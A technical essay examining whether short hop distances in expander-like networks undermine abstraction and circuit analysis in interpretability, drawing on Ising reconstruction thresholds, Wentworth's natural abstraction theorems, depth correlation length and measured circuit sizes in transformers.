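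The simplest way to guess the starting value is to take a majority vote of the values 20 hops away. For d = 3 and t = 0.6, there are 1.57 million of these values, and the starting value shifts their sum up or down by about 57. Chance variation in the sum has a standard deviation of about 1,900, so the vote is nearly useless. At t = 0.8, the shift is about 18,000 and the standard deviation is about 17,000, so the vote is informative.

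In general, the shift is proportional to ((d − 1)t)ʳ, while the variation is at least proportional to the square root of the number of nodes, (d − 1)^(r/2). The shift can grow faster than the variation only if (d − 1)t² is above 1, which for d = 3 means t above 0.707. This condition is the Kesten–Stigum bound, from 1966. According to *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022), it is the exact threshold for two-valued variables, so no method of guessing works below it.

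On a random regular graph, however, Gerschenfeld and Montanari show that reconstruction is possible whenever (d − 1)t is above 1. The distant values reveal the overall majority, and at t = 0.6 a node agrees with that majority about 95% of the time. On the tree, the distant values at the same coupling reveal almost nothing. The results differ, even though the graph looks like a tree around nearly every node, because the tree calculation leaves out the majority shared by the values at the edge of each neighbourhood.

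### Spin glasses

The model so far is a ferromagnet, in which every edge favours matching values. In a spin glass, each edge randomly favours either matching or opposite values. On a tree this makes no real difference, because we can swap the labels +1 and −1 at individual nodes until every edge favours a match. On a graph with cycles, this is usually impossible. If a cycle has an odd number of edges that favour opposite values, no assignment satisfies every edge in the cycle.

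Different paths between two nodes now contribute with random signs and partly cancel. The typical size of their sum depends on the squares of the contributions, so the relevant growth factor is (d − 1)t² instead of (d − 1)t. Gerschenfeld and Montanari prove that the graph and tree thresholds coincide for spin glasses on random graphs with Poisson-distributed degrees, where the average degree replaces d − 1.

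The gap between the two thresholds is related to the spectral gap. For weak coupling, one round of updates roughly multiplies a pattern of average values by β times the adjacency matrix. In a random d-regular graph, the uniform pattern has eigenvalue d, and every other pattern has an eigenvalue of at most about 2√(d − 1). The overall majority can therefore appear at a coupling too weak to sustain any other pattern. Bauerschmidt, Bodineau and Dagallier draw this parallel in *Kawasaki dynamics beyond the uniqueness threshold* (2023). The exact thresholds for β are artanh(1/(d − 1)) and artanh(1/√(d − 1)), or 0.010 and 0.101 for d = 100.

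Bauerschmidt and colleagues also tested whether the majority is the only obstacle to fast equilibrium, using Kawasaki dynamics, which swaps the values of neighbouring nodes and so never changes the magnetisation. They prove that it converges quickly for β below 1/(8√(d − 1)), which is 0.0126 for d = 100. This is only slightly beyond the uniqueness threshold, but they conjecture that convergence stays fast up to the reconstruction threshold. *Fixed-magnetization Ising on random graphs up to reconstruction* (2025) proves that, up to that threshold, a ferromagnet with a fixed magnetisation looks locally like an Ising model on the infinite tree.

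Beyond its threshold, a spin glass has no single quantity like the magnetisation that summarises the distant nodes. Mézard and Parisi argued in 2001 that the configurations split into many groups, called pure states. Each pure state has its own pattern of preferred values, and the overall majority does not identify it. Coja-Oghlan and Perkins proved in *Spin systems on Bethe lattices* (2018) that such a decomposition exists for a broad family of models on random regular graphs. They also showed, in *Bethe states of random factor graphs* (2017), that correlations take a simple form within each state on other random graphs. One would therefore need to know which state the system is in to treat distant nodes as nearly independent.

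Neural networks have both positive and negative weights, so paths can partly cancel there too. But neither Ising threshold applies directly to a trained model, because training sets the weights and signals in most networks travel in one direction.

### A ring with a few shortcuts

Persistent correlations don't require a strict expander. In *On the properties of small-world network models*, Barrat and Weigt studied the ferromagnet on Watts and Strogatz's small-world rings, where each node starts with k neighbours on either side and a fraction p of the edges is rewired.

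Without rewiring (p = 0), correlations fade along the ring at any finite coupling, because the number of nodes at each distance never grows. Stronger coupling only lengthens the stretches of matching values, whose typical length is proportional to e^(k(k+1)β). With rewiring, a stretch of length ξ contains about pξ shortcuts. Once pξ reaches about one, the shortcuts begin to affect the whole system, and at somewhat stronger coupling an overall majority appears.

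Barrat and Weigt simulated rings of 500 to 8,000 nodes with k = 2 and k = 3, and found this transition at a finite coupling for every positive p they tested. In a simplified version they could solve, the critical coupling for small p is about −log(2kp)/(2k). For k = 2, this is 0.80 when p is 1% and 1.38 when p is 0.1%, so cutting the number of shortcuts tenfold less than doubles the critical coupling.

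The shortcuts and the ring both contribute to the transition. When Barrat and Weigt removed the ring edges and kept only the random ones, a transition occurred only if p was above 1 − √((k − 1)/k), or 29% for k = 2. In the simplified model, correlations carried by the ring alone still fade over a finite distance at the transition. The majority forms because shortcuts connect stretches that are far apart on the ring.

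### Wiring and coupling

Correlations can persist at any distance even on a graph without short paths. On an infinite square grid, they persist when t is above √2 − 1, or about 0.414, even though the number of nodes within r hops grows slowly with r. On a random graph with the same degree, 4, the threshold is only 1/3. At t = 0.37, distant nodes are therefore correlated on the random graph but not on the grid.

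No other graph with the same maximum degree can have two lasting phases at weaker coupling. According to *Exact thresholds for Ising-Gibbs samplers on general graphs* (2009), Glauber dynamics converges quickly on every graph of maximum degree d if (d − 1)t is below 1. This rules out two lasting phases, however well connected the graph is. Whether correlations fade with hop distance on an expander therefore depends on the coupling strength.

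## Summarising distant parts of a network when few parts are distant

In the Ising model, distant nodes are nearly independent given the sign of the magnetisation, so this one bit summarises almost all the information that one region contains about a distant one. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, proposes that useful abstractions in general are summaries of this kind, which keep the information about a system that is relevant far away. He expects them to have far fewer dimensions than the system itself, because noise destroys most details on the way. For example, the energy, volume and number of molecules of a gas in a box still help to predict its state much later, while the position of any one molecule soon stops mattering.

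If the distant parts of a neural network could be summarised briefly, a researcher could explain a unit from its surroundings plus that summary. But this works only if most of the network is far from the unit, and in an expander very little of it is.

### Nested Markov blankets

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem applies to a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose edges are direct dependencies. Nested Markov blankets M₁, M₂ and so on surround a variable or region M₀, and each blanket separates everything inside it from everything outside. Information about M₀ can reach a blanket only through the previous one, so the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ), which measures how much Mₙ reveals about M₀, never rises with n. Because it also cannot fall below zero, it approaches a limit, and far enough out almost no information is lost from one blanket to the next.

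Once blankets stop losing information, neighbouring blankets must give the same picture of M₀. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the conditional distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ). In the limit,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁),

and this shared quantity carries all the information that travels. "Far" here means many blankets away. The theorem does not count hops, but the shells of nodes at distance 1, 2, 3 and so on are an obvious choice of blankets.

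The two sides need not match exactly at any finite n. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, then two copies of each copy, and so on, discarding the older strings each time. Each cut adds an independent error with variance σ² to the length. No string matches its parent exactly, but the average length in generation n differs from the original by an error with variance σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ². With only one copy per generation, the variance would be nσ², and the information about the original length would disappear as n grows.

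With seven copies of each string, matching the branching rate of an 8-regular tree, the variance never exceeds σ²/6. Large shells can therefore preserve information better than small ones, and a single number can summarise a large shell. Branching helps preserve information while noise degrades it, much as in the reconstruction problem.

### Seven shells

An 8-regular expander with a million nodes has few shells. The table uses the earlier rough estimate for random graphs.

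| Radius | Nodes on the shell | Share of the ball on the shell | Nodes beyond the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 392 | 86% | 999,500 |
| 5 | 19,000 | 86% | 978,000 |
| 6 | 123,000 | 85% | 855,000 |
| 7 | 521,000 | 78% | 334,000 |
| 8 | 333,000 | 33% | about 460 |

Only about seven shells have a sizeable part of the graph beyond them. If M₀ is a ball of radius 3 instead of a single node, four are left. The shells also contain most of the nodes in the balls they bound. At radius 5, 86% of the ball's nodes lie on its boundary, compared with 0.4% (2,000 of 501,001 nodes) for a ball of radius 500 on a grid. Listing the boundary's values therefore saves almost nothing over listing the whole ball's.

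The theorem's argument guarantees little with so few shells. The losses from one blanket to the next cannot add up to more than the information in M₀. Over 500 shells on a grid, at least one step must therefore lose no more than 0.2% of that information. Over seven shells, the argument guarantees only that some step loses no more than 14%, which is too weak to identify anything as conserved. A compact summary may still exist, as the magnetisation does, but we would not find it with this argument.

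### The Lightcone Theorem

In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth replaces the infinite sequence of blankets with a finite distance. A Gibbs sampler starts from X₀, a complete set of values drawn from the model's distribution, and runs for T steps. At each step it redraws some variables, no two adjacent, according to their neighbours' current values. The final values, X_T, have the same distribution as X₀. Given X₀, any sets of variables in X_T that are at least 2T hops apart are exactly independent.

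A redrawn value affects only its neighbours at the next step, so influence travels at most one hop per step. Two regions 2T hops apart therefore cannot have used any of the same random draws.

X₀ is as large as the model, so it is not yet a useful summary. Wentworth next keeps only the information in X₀ that affects the distribution of X_T. A longer run makes this summary smaller by erasing more detail, but it also increases the distance needed for independence.

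On the expander, the theorem covers most pairs of nodes only if the sampler runs for very few steps. Unless the graph is bipartite, the sampler needs at least three steps to redraw every node once. With T = 3, the theorem covers pairs at least six hops apart, which make up about 98% of the total. With T = 4 it covers a third of all pairs, and with T = 5 almost none. On a grid of the same size, it still covers most pairs at T = 100.

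Regions fare much worse than single nodes. To get an efficient description, Wentworth wants to divide most of the variables into a few large regions at least 2T apart, so that the log-probability of the whole is approximately a sum over regions. He calls this approximation "extremely sketchy" himself, and on an expander such regions do not exist. If two regions are at least 2T hops apart, no walk of k = 2T − 1 steps or fewer joins them, so every polynomial of degree k in the adjacency matrix has only zeros between them. Applying the argument behind the expander mixing lemma to a suitable polynomial gives a limit on their size. In a non-bipartite 8-regular Ramanujan graph, two regions that each contain a share s of the nodes must satisfy

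s/(1 − s) ≤ 2/(7^(k/2) + 7^(−k/2)).

| Steps T | Required distance | Largest possible share in each of two equal regions, expander | Share in each half of a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 39.8% | 49.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| 100 | 200 | none | 40.0% |

By the same calculation, if one region contains half of the million nodes, at most 238 nodes are six or more hops from it. Large regions of an expander are never far apart, even though most pairs of individual nodes are far apart relative to the network's diameter.

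### Wentworth's simulation

Wentworth also tested the proposal numerically. He generated a network of 50,000 Gaussian variables on a planar graph made by triangulating points in two dimensions. Each variable was the sum of its parents, multiplied by random weights of variance 2/3, plus independent noise. He chose a planar graph because most pairs of nodes are far apart in it, as in physical space.

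He then picked separate neighbourhoods of roughly 110 variables and computed the covariance matrix between two of them. In a Gaussian system, the number of nonzero singular values of this matrix is the number of dimensions needed to summarise all the information one neighbourhood contains about the other. For neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables, he found at most seven nonzero singular values and judged that about three were real and the rest were numerical error.

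The summary was also partly the same when he compared the first neighbourhood with a third. He again found about three dimensions, and the two most important directions within the first neighbourhood were nearly identical in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. Other runs gave between two and five dimensions, and the number shared between comparisons varied. The method failed mainly when two neighbourhoods overlapped or lay very close together.

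When Wentworth enlarged a neighbourhood, its boundary grew but the summary kept the same number of dimensions, so the summary was not simply the boundary. A large Markov blanket therefore does not imply a large summary, which also weakens any conclusion drawn from the expander's huge shells alone.

He expected the method to fail on Erdős–Rényi random graphs, because their nodes are almost never far apart. Instead it worked "surprisingly well". The summaries had about 10 or 12 dimensions, still far fewer than the number of variables, but whether they agreed between vantage points was unpredictable. If the random graph had six edges per node, like the triangulation, the typical distance between two nodes would be about six hops. A neighbourhood of 110 nodes would extend two or three hops from its centre, so two neighbourhoods would nearly touch. The result is therefore weak evidence about information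 at a distance, though it suggests that summaries can be compact without much distance.

The loss of agreement matters more for interpretability than the extra dimensions. If each distant region needs a different summary of the same neighbourhood, a researcher cannot replace the neighbourhood with one short description. The simulation does not show whether a larger random graph would need more than 10 or 12 dimensions.

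The choice of weights affects the result too. The system is easy to summarise when weights are small, because noise erases all information over a distance, and when they are large, because a single pattern dominates the whole system. Wentworth set the weights at the boundary between these cases and reasoned that if summaries work at this critical value, they should work at every other value. This is plausible for one family of graphs, but the critical value depends on the wiring, as it does in the Ising model, so a fair comparison between planar and random graphs needs weights tuned separately for each.

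### Objections to the Telephone Theorem

The theorem does not support the claim that summaries are small. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* that it places no limit on the size of P(M₀ | Mₙ) and still holds when every blanket preserves all the information. In that case, the summary may be the whole of M₀. Wentworth had cited the theorem as evidence for low-dimensional summaries. He later accepted the criticism and said that he had relied on intuitions from physics, which may not hold in general.

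A second objection, from *A rough and incomplete review*, is that the theorem applies only to the infinite case, and that its conclusion there is not the limit of any sensible statement about finite cases. The objection is serious for a graph with seven shells. Wentworth agreed that finite distances are the right setting, and the Lightcone Theorem is his attempt to handle them. The independence it establishes is exact at finite T, but the compression step that would make it useful is still speculative.

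A reader of Wentworth's original post raised a different problem. The theorem keeps M₀ fixed as the thing to predict and moves the blanket that supplies the information further away. An abstraction instead has to summarise one nearby thing for many distant receivers, and the theorem doesn't ensure that the same summary serves them all. The simulation on the planar graph suggests that one summary often can, but this became unreliable on the random graphs.

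One reader argued that the Lightcone Theorem discards only information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth replied that the sampler also erases information from X₀ that could have mattered but that noise almost always removes. Another reader objected that the theorem allows any choice of regions, so different researchers might get different abstractions. Wentworth expects different choices to give nearly the same summary if T is large enough. An expander does not allow a large T, so this reply does little to answer the objection for expanders.

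### Redundancy without distance

Wentworth has a second definition of abstraction that does not depend on distance. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), he repeatedly picks one variable, discards its value and redraws it given all the others. Only information that several variables share can survive this process. For example, the speed of a spinning gear survives because it can be recovered from any small patch of the gear, while the vibration of a single atom is lost when that atom is redrawn.

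Information survives longer when more variables hold it. Suppose n people measure a stick, each with an error of about σ, and we repeatedly redraw the stick's length from the measurements, then the measurements from the length. Each round shifts the average measurement by about σ/√n, so after t rounds it has drifted by roughly σ√(t/n). After 100 rounds, the drift is about 0.01σ with a million measurements and about 3σ with ten.

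This definition works well for the ferromagnet on an expander, where it identifies the overall majority as an abstraction without using shells. The resampling process is the same as Glauber dynamics, and above the threshold the majority survives it for a very long time. In a spin glass, however, the surviving information may be which of many pure states the system is in, and no single number describes that.

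Wentworth also sketches a proof that the surviving information contains the Telephone Theorem's summary for every infinite sequence of nested, non-overlapping blankets. If the proof is correct, one summary serves all distant receivers, which would answer the objection about varying only the sender. But if every combination of values is possible, resampling a finite system eventually erases all the information. The definition therefore needs either a time limit or an infinite system, and in the stick example, what survives depends on whether the number of measurements or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. A reader also noted that the argument does not show that a low-dimensional summary exists.

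Redundancy can also be trivial. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe a system in which every variable appears exactly twice, so all its information counts as redundant. Redrawing several variables at once would avoid this case, but it requires choosing how many to redraw.

They also describe an unpublished version of Wentworth's theorem that needs no chain of blankets. It removes variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about a target Y. With n variables, these losses cannot all exceed H(Y)/n, where H(Y) is the total information in Y, so at some point removing any one of the remaining variables loses at most that much. For a million variables, the bound is a millionth of H(Y), compared with a seventh for the expander's shells. But the loss might be small only because the remaining variables contain no information about Y.

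Both definitions depend on the choice of variables, which is a particular problem in neural networks. If we ignore normalisation, we can mix the channels of a residual stream with an invertible matrix and adjust the surrounding weights to keep the model's output the same. Information that was redundant between two channels may then appear in only one.

### Depth as a chain of blankets

A layered network has another sequence of blankets that does not depend on the wiring within its layers. If each layer reads only the previous layer's output, the full state after any layer separates everything earlier from everything later. In a transformer, this state is the residual stream at every position. GPT-2 small has 24 such blankets after its embedding, one after each attention or MLP step, even though any two components joined by a path are only one or two hops apart.

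Each of these blankets is very large. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream of GPT-2 small contains 768,000 numbers. The blanket must include vectors from other positions as well, because later attention layers can read from them. Depth therefore separates early computation from late computation, but it does not separate units within the same layer.

A trained network in ordinary use also adds no noise between layers. A layer loses information only when it maps different inputs to the same output, and a residual layer may never do this. The Telephone Theorem is then true but uninformative, and it is more useful to ask how quickly differences between inputs become too small or too scrambled to matter.

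Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, answer it for networks with random weights. They follow two inputs through a wide, fully connected network and calculate the correlation c_l between their states at layer l. Away from a critical point, it approaches a fixed value c* as

|c_l − c*| ∝ e^(−l/ξ),

where ξ is the depth correlation length. Their analysis depends on the quantity

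χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* z)²],

where σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, φ is the activation function, q* is the typical squared size of its input, and z is a standard Gaussian variable. If χ is below 1, even very different inputs end up in the same state, and ξ = −1/log χ. If χ is above 1, even nearly identical inputs drift apart. At χ = 1, called the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite.

For χ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers, and for χ = 0.99 it is about 99.5. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on images and found that training succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ, where the difference from c* has shrunk to 0.25% of its initial size. They did not explain why the limit is about 6ξ. Dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, removes the critical point, because identical inputs then produce different states. Dropping as little as 1% of the activations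 limited trainable depth to about 100 layers.

The formula depends on the variance of a unit's summed inputs, not on which units supply them. A sparse random layer with many inputs per unit and suitably rescaled weights should therefore have nearly the same ξ as a dense one. Unlike ξ, hop distance changes drastically under expander wiring.

The theory describes networks only before training, and its original version covers only bounded activation functions, which excludes ReLU. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) extends it to ReLU, for which the critical weight variance is σ_w² = 2. Random variation in networks of finite width adds corrections that grow with the ratio of depth to width. With weak dropout at the critical point, reducing the dropout rate a hundredfold lengthens ξ about tenfold for smooth activations but only about 4.6-fold for ReLU.

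Differences still shrink with depth when ξ is infinite. At the critical point without dropout, the gap between c_l and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/l for smooth activations and 1/l² for ReLU. Between layers 10 and 100, it falls roughly tenfold for smooth activations and a hundredfold for ReLU.

Transformers also have residual connections. As Fernandez Sarmiento notes, these change how correlations develop with depth, so the formulas above do not give ξ for a transformer. For a trained model, researchers would have to measure how many layers differences between inputs last.

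## Does short distance between units undermine circuit analysis?

Most circuit research starts with one behaviour and looks for the units that produce it, rather than starting with distant parts of the network. An expander has almost no distant parts to summarise, but whether its short paths hinder this research depends on what researchers assume about the units. The word "locality" covers at least four different assumptions.

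### Four assumptions

The sparsity assumption is that a few units and connections are enough to produce a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists it among the key assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. In *Zoom In*, an early study of circuits in an image model, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) often worked with fewer than a dozen features, but noted that circuits can be much larger.

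The containment assumption is that changing one unit has limited side effects. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, find that several common methods rely on versions of it. Activation patching, for example, replaces a unit's value with its value on another input. To interpret the result, a researcher must assume that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Lin and Liu checked ten papers for assumptions of this kind. None had a section on them, and four did not state them at all. However, the sample was hand-picked and only one person coded it.

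Containment often fails in practice. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) cites a case in which changing very few neurons substantially damaged a model's general language performance. One possible reason is that a weight can take part in many circuits, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes. Olah and colleagues ask only that anyone who understands a circuit can predict what an edit to its weights will change. Such a prediction can be correct even when the effects spread widely.

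The modularity assumption is that the network divides into weakly coupled modules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as decomposing a network and studying its parts in isolation, which works only if the parts are somewhat independent. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity, in which groups of units have denser connections inside than between them, from functional modularity, in which components work somewhat independently and specialise.

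The direct-input assumption is that a researcher can explain a unit by the units that feed directly into it. Olah and colleagues explain their model's curve detectors mainly by simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, though they acknowledge many smaller connections. The software *circuit-tracer* uses a similar idea when it computes direct effects between features.

### The argument from short paths

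The argument against locality has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Circuit analysis needs explanations confined to a small neighbourhood of a unit.
2. In a network whose diameter grows only with log n, a few hops from any unit cover most of the network.
3. Circuit analysis therefore fails in such a network.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, make a related argument. They blame the poor interpretability of deep networks on dense interconnection, which lets many features interact in ways that are hard to separate. But interactions are not the same thing as short paths, as one of their own examples shows. In a generalised additive model, the output is

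y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

If we draw each function as a unit, every input is two hops from the output. The model is still easy to interpret, because each input makes a separate contribution. It becomes harder to interpret when we add terms that combine inputs. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs and about a million combinations of any size.

The premise about coverage is true of expanders, as the earlier examples showed. But the premise about neighbourhoods is mistaken, because having few relevant connections is not the same as having a small radius.

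### A toy network

We can see the difference by stacking six of the randomly wired layers described earlier, with 1,024 units each and 32 inputs per unit. We want to explain one output unit on one task, reporting whether 64 particular inputs are all 1.

Each relevant unit takes input from two relevant units in the previous layer, with values a and b, and outputs ReLU(a + b − 1). The output is 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise, so six layers combine the 64 relevant inputs into one answer. The other 960 inputs are zero on this task, and high thresholds keep all the remaining units at zero. Those units still have nonzero weights, and the network may use them for other tasks.

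| Layers back from the output | Units the wiring allows to matter | Units that do matter | Connections the wiring allows to matter | Connections that do matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| 2 | about 650 | 4 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 8 | about 21,000 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 16 | 32,768 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 32,768 | 32 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 64 | 32,768 | 64 |
| Total | about 4,800 | 126 | about 120,000 | 126 |

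Only about one candidate connection in 950 matters, so the sparsity assumption holds. But half of the relevant units are six hops away, the maximum distance in the network. The whole circuit therefore fits only within a six-hop radius, which also includes every other candidate. Within one hop, there are 30 irrelevant units and only two relevant ones.

We could fix the premise by saying that circuit analysis needs a small set of units rather than a small neighbourhood. The premise would then be true, but the conclusion would no longer follow, because a large neighbourhood can contain a small set of units.

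### Dense transformers have even shorter paths

The argument would also rule out circuit analysis of ordinary transformers, where every component is already one hop from the output. If short paths were enough to defeat circuit analysis, it should fail more badly in transformers than in the toy network.

A critic could reply that it does fail there. But if short hop distances were the cause, circuits should stay large as long as the distances stay short. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tests this. Its graphs include an edge from every component to every later one, which gives 2,041 candidate edges for GPT-2 small and 43,993 for the largest model. The method repeatedly removes the least important edges, then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges.

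This method produced circuits that were on average 8.1 times smaller than those the best standard search found in the unmodified models. Running the same search without the training gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases. The training changed the weights but not the candidate edges, so models with the same hop distances can have circuits of very different sizes. However, the small circuits were found in the retrained models, so they do not show that the original models relied on so few connections.

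Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in weight-sparse transformers than in dense ones with similar loss. This is less useful as a test of whether distance matters, because removing weights reduces the number of connections and can also lengthen the paths between units.

### Contributions that a search can miss

The comparison with dense transformers depends on the circuits found in them being reasonably complete, and there are good reasons to doubt this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a pathway identified by intervention may be only one of several that produce a behaviour. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that showing a unit is necessary does not show that researchers have found all the relevant units. According to *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), when circuits are redundant, some units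 matter only after the main circuit is removed.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that, for two of six published circuits, knocking out the complete model had less effect than knocking out the circuit alone. The two effects should have been the same if the rest of the model had no influence on the task.

Many small omissions can also add up. The search described earlier kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for one behaviour of GPT-2 small. Suppose each discarded edge has a thousandth of the effect of a typical kept one. If the discarded effects have random signs, they add up to about 0.2 of a kept edge. If they all have the same sign, they add up to about 32 kept edges, nearly half the number in the circuit.

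Short paths let every unit reach the output, which makes such contributions possible, but they do not determine how large the contributions are or whether they cancel. This objection therefore weakens the claim that circuit analysis already works in dense models, but it does not show that hop distance makes it fail.

### A longer list of candidates

Short paths do make circuit analysis harder, because a researcher can no longer exclude units by distance. If each unit in the toy network took input from 32 neighbouring units instead of 32 random ones, only 187 of the 1,024 inputs could affect a given output. The number of candidate connections would fall from about 120,000 to about 15,000.

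Short distances between units need not make the search for a circuit longer. A researcher can start at the output, test its 32 incoming connections, keep the two that matter, and repeat this for the units they come from. Finding the whole circuit means testing the inputs of 63 units, which takes 63 × 32 = 2,016 tests whether those inputs are random or neighbouring. If each unit received input from all 1,024 units in the layer before, it would take 64,512. The number of tests depends on how many direct inputs each unit has, not on the network's diameter.

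The longer list of candidates matters more when testing one connection at a time is not enough. If a backup route takes over whenever the main one is cut, removing either alone changes nothing, so the researcher has to test pairs. The random wiring has eight times as many candidate connections as the neighbouring wiring, which gives it 64 times as many pairs (about 7.2 billion, compared with about 114 million).

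Short paths also let a change spread to more units if it escapes the circuit. Changing one input of the toy network alters the signal on about 32 connections. When inputs have normal values, the thresholds block this signal everywhere outside the circuit. But an experiment that sets the input to 10 instead of 1 might push other units over their thresholds, and three layers later the change could reach any of the 1,024 units. If each unit took its inputs from neighbouring units instead, the change could reach at most 94. Setting a removed edge to zero carries a related risk, because it could push the network into an unfamiliar state. Senthil Kumar reduces this risk by using the edge's value on a matched prompt instead.

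### One hop away, but too many

A unit's direct inputs are one hop away in every network, so the network's diameter doesn't affect whether they explain the unit, but the number of inputs does. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated a separate virtual weight for each direct interaction between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

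Many of these weights hardly matter. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01 nats. Large weights don't always have a useful function either. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

Even so, there are too many useful weights to read one by one. From a sample, Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take about 45 million. They suspect that a better choice of units would shorten the description, which would help without changing any hop distance in the original network.

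### Modules and cuts

Expansion threatens modularity more directly than it threatens the other assumptions. In an 8-regular Ramanujan graph with a million nodes, at least 34% of the 8,000 edge ends in any group of 1,000 nodes belong to edges that leave the group. If we divide the toy network into ten equal modules, each with a tenth of every layer, even the best division is not very modular, because at least about 59% of the connections must run between modules. Assigning units to modules at random would put 90% of the connections between modules.

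Short paths alone do not have this effect. In the small-world ring with 1% of its edges rewired, a stretch of 1,000 nodes also has about 8,000 edge ends, but only about 100 of them belong to edges that leave the stretch. The mean distance between nodes in the ring is still a few tens of hops. According to *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, brains also have a small-world architecture, and functional modularity arises alongside it.

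These counts treat all connections as equally strong, but training makes some stronger than others. In the toy network, the 126 relevant connections are isolated from everything else on their task, even though the wiring has no small cuts. Sharkey and colleagues describe brain-inspired modular training, which places neurons in an artificial space and encourages short connections. It increases modularity with little loss of performance, but only on small-scale tasks, according to Seet and colleagues. A network trained this way can become modular because the connections between its modules weaken, even if they all remain in the wiring diagram.

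The result also depends on what we count as a unit. Take two neurons that compute

y₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂.

Each output depends on both inputs, so the neurons can't be divided into independent groups. But y₁ + y₂ = 4(x₁ + x₂) and y₁ − y₂ = 2(x₁ − x₂), so the sum and the difference pass through without affecting each other. A nonlinear function applied to each neuron can mix them, so this separation is not guaranteed in a real network.

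Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for subspaces that act as modules in vision models, language models and recurrent networks. Networks that were not modular neuron by neuron often had clearly separate subspaces, and researchers could intervene on one computation by targeting its subspace. An expander could still have separate subspaces, even though its lack of small cuts rules out well-separated groups of neurons in the wiring.

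### Which assumptions depend on hop distance

| Assumption | Does it depend on hop distance? | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A few units and connections suffice for a behaviour | No | How many connections have a real effect, wherever they are |
| An intervention on one unit has contained effects | Partly, because units out of reach cannot change | How strongly the change affects units within reach |
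| The network divides into weakly coupled modules | Not directly, since small-world graphs combine modules with short paths | The number and strength of connections between modules, and the choice of units |
| A researcher can explain a unit from its direct inputs | No, because direct inputs are always one hop away | How many inputs matter, and whether the researcher understands them |

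## What measured circuits show about locality

Researchers have measured how many units a behaviour needs, how far the effects of removing a component spread, and how well trained networks divide into clusters. Most of the networks were dense, and the researchers seldom set out to vary hop distance. In some experiments, however, the result changed while the shortest paths stayed the same, which helps separate distance from other causes.

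### How small the circuits are

The early circuits in language models came from GPT-2 small and used whole attention heads and MLPs as units. Two standard tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model copies a person's name from earlier in the sentence, and the greater-than task, for which automated search kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Smaller units gave much larger circuits. According to Gao and colleagues, a later method that uses sparse autoencoder features needs thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain behaviour. In a dense transformer, nearly every unit of either kind is within a hop or two of every later one, so the difference in circuit size comes from the choice of units rather than from distance.

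Gao and colleagues measured circuits on 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in Python code. For each task, they trained a mask that switches off as many nodes as possible while reaching a task loss of 0.15. The mask switches off a node by fixing it at its average activation on the pretraining data. This procedure produced the sixteenfold difference between weight-sparse and dense models. Switching off the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest on severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

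They also worked through three circuits by hand. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, but its four main components (two neurons, a key channel and a value channel) have 41 edges in total, so even one hop away, most connections are irrelevant to the task. If components typically have about ten edges and short cycles are rare, about 900 nodes lie within three hops of any one component.

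The second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. In simplified form it has seven nodes and four edges. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the less important components omitted from the simplified form add another 1,217. The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, using two attention hops. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token that gives its value, and a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token. The circuit's seven channels have 100 edges.

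A circuit with few units can still depend on the whole text. The bracket circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over all earlier tokens. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets give an average of 0.1 in a text of 20 tokens and 0.01 in a text of 200. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would therefore cause the model to make errors, and they did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

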